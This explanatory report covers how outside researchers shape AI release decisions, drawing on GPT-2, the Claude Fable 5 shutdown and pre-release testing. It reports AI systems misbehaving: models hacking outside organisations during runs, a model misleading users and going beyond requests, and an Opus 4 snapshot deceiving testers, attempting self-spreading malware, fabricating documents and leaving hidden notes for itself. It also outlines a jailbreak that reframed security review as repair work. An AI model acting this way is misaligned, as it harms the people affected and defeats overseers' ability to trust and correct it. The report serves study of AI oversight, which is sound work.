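# How outside researchers influence decisions to release or restrict AI models

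## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and where outsiders come in

After a company trains an advanced AI model, its executives usually decide who may use it and under what restrictions, though since June 2026 the US government has made that decision in some cases. Outside researchers, meaning anyone who studies a model without working for its developer, have no vote but can influence the decision. They include academics, paid testers, security professionals and staff of rival AI companies. Some test a model before launch by arrangement with the company. Others report flaws after launch, publish their findings, sign open letters or advise governments on the rules.

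### Kinds of release

A release decision is a choice to make a model available, limit it, delay it, change its safeguards or withdraw it. A company usually makes several such decisions about the same model as it widens access from its own staff towards the public, and it may stop at any point.

| Choice | Who can use the model | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and automated systems | Yes, but not the effects of what the model has already done |
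| Limited preview | A few chosen customers or testers | Yes |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, sometimes with looser safeguards | Yes, user by user |
| General availability | Anyone, through the company's servers | Yes, at a cost to customers who depend on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | No |
| Stricter or looser safeguards | The same users as before | Yes, though answers already given stay out |
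| Withdrawal | No one outside the company | Yes |

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, retrain it and remove its safeguards, so a company cannot undo a decision to publish them. A company can also lose control of the weights by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

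Incidents in 2026 showed that an AI model can affect people outside the company without being released. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI startup, and nine days later Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three organizations during evaluation runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both cases. Many of the known incidents involved OpenAI models that the company never meant to release, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). In November, as staff at both companies debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic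 has since treated general release and internal deployment as separate decisions. It has paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable of their time) and postponed the full internal deployment of one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

### Safeguards and the ways past them

Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. They include training the model to refuse requests such as how to make a nerve agent, limiting who has access, and monitoring what users do. Another safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. If the main model starts to explain how to grow a lethal virus, the classifier cuts the answer off.

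A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. For example, a model that refuses a question might answer it when the user rephrases it as dialogue for a novel. Developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests, than about jailbreaks that work only on one narrow task.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. For example, the researcher might give the company a month to retrain its classifier before publishing a paper.

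How strict to make a classifier is a release decision, because a strict one also blocks legitimate questions from people such as vaccine researchers. Companies deal with this partly through trusted access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers. It also provides for bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws under set terms.

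### How a company decides

Most leading developers make release decisions under a published safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits it for this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks. Nine had stated conditions under which they would halt a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, but leaves them to describe their own thresholds.

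OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework requires a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking to have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability to have them during development too.

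At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to consult outsiders before an ordinary launch. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts. Anthropic writes that it will "usually" seek feedback from trusted external parties on its risk reports, the assessments it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic does commit to a full external review when a report covers models able to automate AI research and omits information readers need to judge it. The reviewers may receive the report up to a week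 after the board does, and they have 30 days to comment, by which time the executives have already made their decision. Anthropic says it hopes to move the review earlier.

The companies can also rewrite their own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its framework to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the new risk reports allow Anthropic to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Outside researchers therefore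 have a harder task, because showing that a model is dangerous no longer shows that the company's own rules require it to hold the model back.

Still, companies sometimes halt training or releases themselves, and in 2026 some of the largest halts followed their own tests. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might meet its Critical threshold for hacking, and it paused part of its training for two weeks. Its framework had committed it to pausing at that point, and it had never before paused training over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own researchers found that the model was more willing to mislead users and to go beyond what they had asked for. Because companies also delay models unprompted, a delay may not be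 the result of outside pressure.

### Where each channel enters

Pre-release testing is the channel through which outsiders' evidence can reach executives before they decide whether to release a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that without it, nobody outside the company can detect a dangerous capability until the public already has the model, and by then the launch safeguards may hide how capable it is. They also note that companies often arrange these tests voluntarily, and that testers tend to get days when they would want weeks. Apollo Research, a safety lab, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

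Most flaw reports come after launch, when many more people can probe the model. By then, the developer can tighten the safeguards, cut off some users or withdraw the model. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident through channels including support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators and the press. A newspaper story can therefore prompt the same internal investigation as a private report, so published findings can reach the company even if their author never contacted it.

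Open letters and advice to governments often influence releases indirectly. Signatories and advisers may focus on a single launch, but they can also push for changes to the framework or law that governs a company's decisions about future models. Advice to governments can now affect individual models too. In June 2026, after an outside report, the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline using an export control directive (an order that a product may not reach foreign nationals without a licence). US agencies also review some models before launch under a new federal framework.

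### GPT-2, an early graded release

OpenAI tried out much of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that came in four sizes and is weak by present standards. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, so in February it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI spread the release over nine months to study each size before deciding about the next, and to give the public time to become a little more sceptical of what it read. Because OpenAI was publishing the weights, it could not undo a release, only withhold the next version.

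While the public had only a smaller version of GPT-2, OpenAI let four outside institutions study the full model. The first public version was only 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism studied what extremists could do with the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its output after the model was trained further. Each partner signed a non-commercial agreement, drew text from the model through a secure interface, or did both.

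Some critics called the arrangement a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, and one group published a similar model partly to show that it could. The replicators reduced what OpenAI could achieve by waiting, without giving it any advice. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since a motivated group could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released them.

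### Testing for influence

Outsiders influenced a release if something changed that probably would not have changed without them. The change itself is usually easy to check, since launch dates, lists of permitted users and withdrawals leave traces. Showing that it depended on outsiders requires some evidence of what the company would otherwise have done, and the best evidence is a plan the company put on record before the outsiders spoke.

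In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it expected to release the full GPT-2 model in a few months, but that a partner's findings could change this. The findings were mixed. Cornell's early work had made OpenAI more cautious. In it, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. By November Cornell had scored the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead. Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies, which seems like a reason to hold back. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its original plan, and said its partners had added to its confidence. Worse results might have stopped the release, but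 on the available record the partners did not change the outcome.

A footnote in the same 2019 report describes a much clearer case. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would publish his version, but he changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

Most cases fall somewhere between those two. Hugging Face had itself detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI's announcement in July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes that immediately after the incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. That decision is strongly linked to the incident. The link to the two-week training pause is less clear, because OpenAI gives the evidence about Astra as a second reason and told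 reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Either reason might have been enough on its own, so the most one can say is that the incident contributed to the pause.

### Testing for accountability

Outside influence can do harm if the advice is wrong or the adviser has something to gain. Accountability depends on whether the advice and the adviser are on record, whether the adviser has disclosed any conflict of interest, whether those affected can reply, and whether anyone corrects the errors. Those affected include the developer, its customers, and anyone a dangerous model might hurt.

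The GPT-2 partnerships were fairly transparent. OpenAI named the partners, described their work and published a generic version of the agreement they signed. Researchers from Cornell and Middlebury co-authored OpenAI's own report on the release, so they were not very independent of the company, but the title page lists their affiliations and readers can take that into account. After OpenAI released the full weights, anyone could test the findings.

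The weak point was that the partners depended on OpenAI for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that in staged releases generally, auditors may appear to risk losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, instead of the company.

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. That November, it corrected its own assessment when Solaiman and colleagues reported that the threat from less skilled actors was less immediate than they had thought.

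## How one outside report took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and shut it down three days later, after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told senior officials about it the day before the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Amazon's report set off the shutdown, but officials already had other reasons to distrust Anthropic, and the Commerce Department gave no reasons in its order.

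### The launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to a small group of vetted users. Models of this class can find vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and combine several into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic considered the first such model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release to the public. In April it offered that model only through Project Glasswing, a trusted access programme that began with 12 US technology and financial firms, including Amazon. The programme was meant to let the firms repair their own software before hackers had similar tools.

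Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safety classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. Someone who got slightly past the classifiers would then usually still get only harmless answers. As a result, Fable 5 refused a good deal of ordinary security work, and security professionals joked about the refusals on launch day.

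According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours testing these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said when it released the model that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government did not object.

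### From a test at Amazon to a government order

Amazon had good reason not to damage Anthropic, whose model it was testing, although the two companies also compete. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and had pledged up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic had committed $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which sold access to Fable 5 from launch day. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in its second-quarter results, mostly from its Anthropic investments, according to Fortune (2026).

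It is unclear why Amazon ran the test. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, says that AWS shares responsibility for the safety of the models it hosts and may well test all of them this way. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request when it spoke to officials, and the government was already looking for problems.

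The researchers told Anthropic what they had found, and Anthropic then asked Katie Moussouris to review their report. Moussouris runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Up to this point, the case was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. He mentioned the bypass, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because hackers might use it against banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. They said Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. It is unknown whether he expected the government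 to act against Anthropic alone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had a real chance to fix the problem on Friday. Officials told Axios they had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, and one told Politico that export controls were a last resort (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). But an Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details.

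Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

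Under US export rules, giving a technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreign users living in the country and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### What the bypass could do

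Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Moussouris and from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and one of Anthropic's Opus models. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers presented the job as repair work. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs, a manual process that took several steps.

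Moussouris did not think this counted as getting past a safeguard. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, and she considered this the most valuable help a model can give them. She also argued that blocking the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to find flaws in someone else's software.

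Anthropic's description, unlike Moussouris's, spells out that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Security professionals call such code a proof of concept, and Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that it seems to be what alarmed the White House. A proof of concept can serve as a blueprint for an attack, but defenders also routinely write them to find out how serious a flaw is.

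After the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weights model, all found the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models. Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, agreed. He said Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 search a huge codebase for hours and then build a working attack from what it found, which is what Mythos does unusually well.

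None of this persuaded the officials. They told Politico they had proof that Amazon's findings raised a national security concern. One told Axios that other models did not worry the administration in the same way because none had reached the level of Mythos. The officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

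The main question is whether to judge a bypass by what it produced or by what the model behind the safeguards could do. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers with those of weaker models and found no difference. Officials saw the bypass as a sign that attackers could reach Mythos. Their worry was reasonable, since only the safeguards separated the public from Mythos's abilities. But it assumes that a narrow bypass makes a broad one more likely, and no one has published evidence of that for Fable 5. According to press accounts, officials also demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

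Anthropic has the better evidence about what the bypass produced, though it was testing in its own defence. Other researchers could run most of the same models, but they would need Amazon's report to repeat the comparison.

### The security professionals' letter

On Sunday, June 14, Stamos published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to handle such assessments openly in future. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. They said models had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year. They also said the best Chinese open-weights models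 were only months behind the American ones, and argued that the order would therefore take a good tool away from defenders and leave attackers with plenty of others.

The signatories also set out how they thought the government should regulate AI models, if it was going to. Defense One (2026) counted four recommendations:

- Regulators should rely on scientific evaluation, with input from industry and academia.
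- They should make the rules through a democratic process.
- They should enforce the rules openly and fairly, and give companies time to fix problems.
- They should restrict models only as far as public safety requires.

Reports of the number of signatures differ, mainly because the list was still growing. Axios counted more than 40 on Sunday evening. On Monday, Bracy reported nearly 80 and Kahn about 100. SC Media counted 126 early that week, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* put the total at nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories came from companies such as Adobe, Zoom, Sophos, Nvidia and Google, and one had been the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer.

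Almost none of the signatories had read Amazon's report. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had, and that her colleagues were staking their reputations on the belief that nothing in it could justify the order. Many of them use other models for security work every day, so they could speak from experience about what those models do. But they relied on Moussouris, Anthropic and Stamos's conversations for what Amazon had found. Anthropic's tests later supported them, but they could not have known when they signed that the report contained nothing worse than they had been told.

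Some critics of the order disliked the letter too. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said that its statements contradicted one another and that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. There is some tension in the argument, because defenders lose less when Fable 5 disappears if other models can do the same work. Stamos answered that defenders need the best models not only to find bugs but also, for example, to detect attacks and respond automatically, and that Fable 5 had looked very promising for this.

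### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday, June 16. Stamos said that day that Anthropic could not tell what would satisfy the administration, because nobody had written down a standard. He believed the company had already made small changes to its classifier, and he advised officials to declare victory and lift the controls. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement.

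Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This trusted access was similar to Anthropic's original release of Mythos, except that the government now approved the list of recipients. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

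Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it does, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and she was right. She had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it, which was wrong, at least for this technique.

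The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Amy Herzog, AWS's security chief, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's specialists had worked with Anthropic on the new safeguards and that the result did not give adversaries significant new capabilities.

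The government also wanted promises about the future. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw Lutnick's June 30 letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for this and later models, and inform it of malicious activity. In a fuller list that it published, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to report significant jailbreaks to officials quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

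Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, but he did not define what would count as either. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the exact terms of the commitments are undisclosed, and that Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal if the government acts again. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had no say in the government's decisions to impose and lift the controls.

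### Whether the report caused the shutdown

The timing is the best evidence that Amazon's report led to the order. The government knew about the launch and let it go ahead, and the order came about a day after Jassy's calls. Without the report, Fable 5 would very probably have stayed online that Friday.

Fable 5 might have gone offline later even without the outside report. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released the model, according to a *Washington Post* story that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. heise online's *Anthropic*, citing *Wired*, identifies the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom says there is no basis for linking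 it to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecoms firm's access soon after the government asked. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that the *Post* belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, and that its anonymously sourced story makes Amazon's part look smaller.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a related explanation from a person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this in their talks about the bypass. The order's wording somewhat supports the idea that Amazon's report was not officials' only concern. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards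 and was available only to vetted partners. Worry about who those partners were would be a much stronger reason to restrict Mythos 5 than a flaw in Fable 5.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order. Stamos thought officials might have panicked over something they did not fully understand, or might have wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's label in August and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling makes political hostility more believable as a motive in general, but it proves nothing about the June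 order.

At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, Axios reported. It is impossible to say whether they confirmed Amazon's finding, passed on the same story or had complaints of their own without knowing who they were or what they told officials. CyberScoop also mentions a second security researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5.

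Anthropic's reaction may have mattered as much as the bypass did. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had tried to fix the problem or pause access, and called the company "overly confident". Seeking an independent opinion may also have hurt Anthropic, because officials apparently distrusted the reviewer it chose. Axios quoted a source who said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", though she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

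The government's official explanation leaves Amazon out. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He added that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have changed its assessment after more testing, or officials may have relied on a different one, but there is no way to tell without seeing the evaluation.

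On this evidence, the controls probably came when they did because of Amazon's report, which may well also be why they covered Fable 5. Some officials seem to have wanted controls on Mythos even without the report.

### What ended the controls

Lutnick credited Anthropic's own actions, writing in the June 30 letter that the company had taken steps, in close coordination with the government, to address the risks. In September he told Axios, "They've done what we asked." The new classifier was the most concrete of those steps, but the government also needed commitments about future models, so repairing the bypass can't have been enough. The fix is also hard to separate from the talks, because Anthropic developed the classifier while they were under way.

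Who negotiated may also have made a difference. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, held several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross and played a key role in repairing relations, according to Axios. Lutnick addressed his June 30 letter to Brown instead of Amodei, whom the administration had been attacking. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. It had just filed for a stock market listing, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would have worried that the government could switch off its main products.

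There is much less evidence that the open letter worked. Nearly 150 people had signed it by June 16, the day the talks stalled, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted another two weeks. The signatories got the outcome they wanted for the two models but little of the process they had asked for. The government both imposed and ended the controls by private letter to one company. It never publicly accepted that Fable 5's answers were no more dangerous than those of other models, which was the central technical question.

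The letter could still have made the controls politically harder to keep. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model (the signatories' main point), which tests the department had relied on, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to respond. They wanted answers by June 26. The government partly restored Mythos 5 that day, but nothing on record connects this to the questions, and the talks are enough to explain it.

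## Outside testing before release

Several outside organisations tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026, but Amazon's researchers still got past one safeguard within days. What outside testers can find depends largely on whom the developer chooses, which version it gives them, how much time it allows and what it lets them publish.

### How a test works

The developer decides which outside testers to invite. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people or sabotage their work, to test Claude Opus 4 in 2025. OpenAI has brought in Apollo, METR and SecureBio, a group that specialises in biological risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it cannot approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most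 Dangerous Behaviours*. UK AISI announced a similar partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISI, now takes part in the US government's approval of some releases.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access that testers can have to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the output, which sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets testers see all of the internals and retrain the model.

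The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each phrase:

| Access level | What testers get | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
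| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

On their reading, a developer that gives testers the least access of the three is already following "best practice".

Testers and developers also have to agree on whether the safeguards will be on during testing. To measure what a model can do, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with harmful requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The safeguards have to be on when testers are measuring how well they work. When UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied helpful-only models and unreleased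 prototypes of the safeguards. It also shared its internal policy on biological misuse and the chain of thought of its monitoring models, and it switched off some protections so that the testers could attack others separately. With this access, testers can see why an attack failed and adjust it, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal.

Test periods range from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Testers with more time can design methods for the particular model, fix faults in their own set-up and rerun tests that give odd results. Results also depend on how much computing the testers use. When UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits. An attacker who used more tokens might therefore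 achieve more with the model than the testers did.

The developer usually also decides what testers may publish. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for its gpt-oss models under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public summary to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how an unpublished draft differed from the final paper. METR says its conclusions did not change. Sato, a METR staff member, has listed what METR cut from its report on GPT-5: details of the assurances OpenAI had given, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR sent OpenAI on August 1, 2025. Sato considers this kind of review reasonable for a public document that is not meant as formal oversight.

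The public generally sees test results too late to object to the launch. UK AISI published its assessment of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities on April 30, 2026, when the model was already on general release (Willison, 2026). The developer gives the findings to the people who advise it on the release. OpenAI passed METR's recommendations on gpt-oss to its Safety Advisory Group. For GPT-5.5, the group worked from an internal version of OpenAI's safety report, so it learned about the outside tests at least partly through OpenAI's account of them.

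### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave Apollo a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 from before training had finished and asked it to assess the model for sabotage and related behaviour. Apollo mostly used methods from its earlier research. It placed the model in invented situations, usually told it to pursue some goal "at any cost", and checked whether the model schemed to achieve that goal.

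The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Sometimes it doubled down when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents, or left hidden notes for future instances of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the model, internally or externally.

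Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety report it published with the model, that Apollo's findings largely matched its own observations of the snapshot. It attributed the behaviour mostly to the model obeying harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a fault it was already seeing in its own tests. Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset that included examples of such instructions. It restored the data and made several other changes. It said that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge, but it called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

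Anthropic released the final Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, without results from Apollo's tests on that version. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. Anthropic disclosed Apollo's advice itself, and outlets including Fortune (2025) reported it.

Apollo probably made little difference to the release. Anthropic had found the same problem itself and would very likely have fixed it anyway. But Apollo provided an independent second opinion and a public record that a tester had advised against release. If Apollo had repeated its tests on the final model, the results would have been far more informative, since Anthropic's claim that the problem was gone rested on its own scenarios.

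### The reviews of gpt-oss

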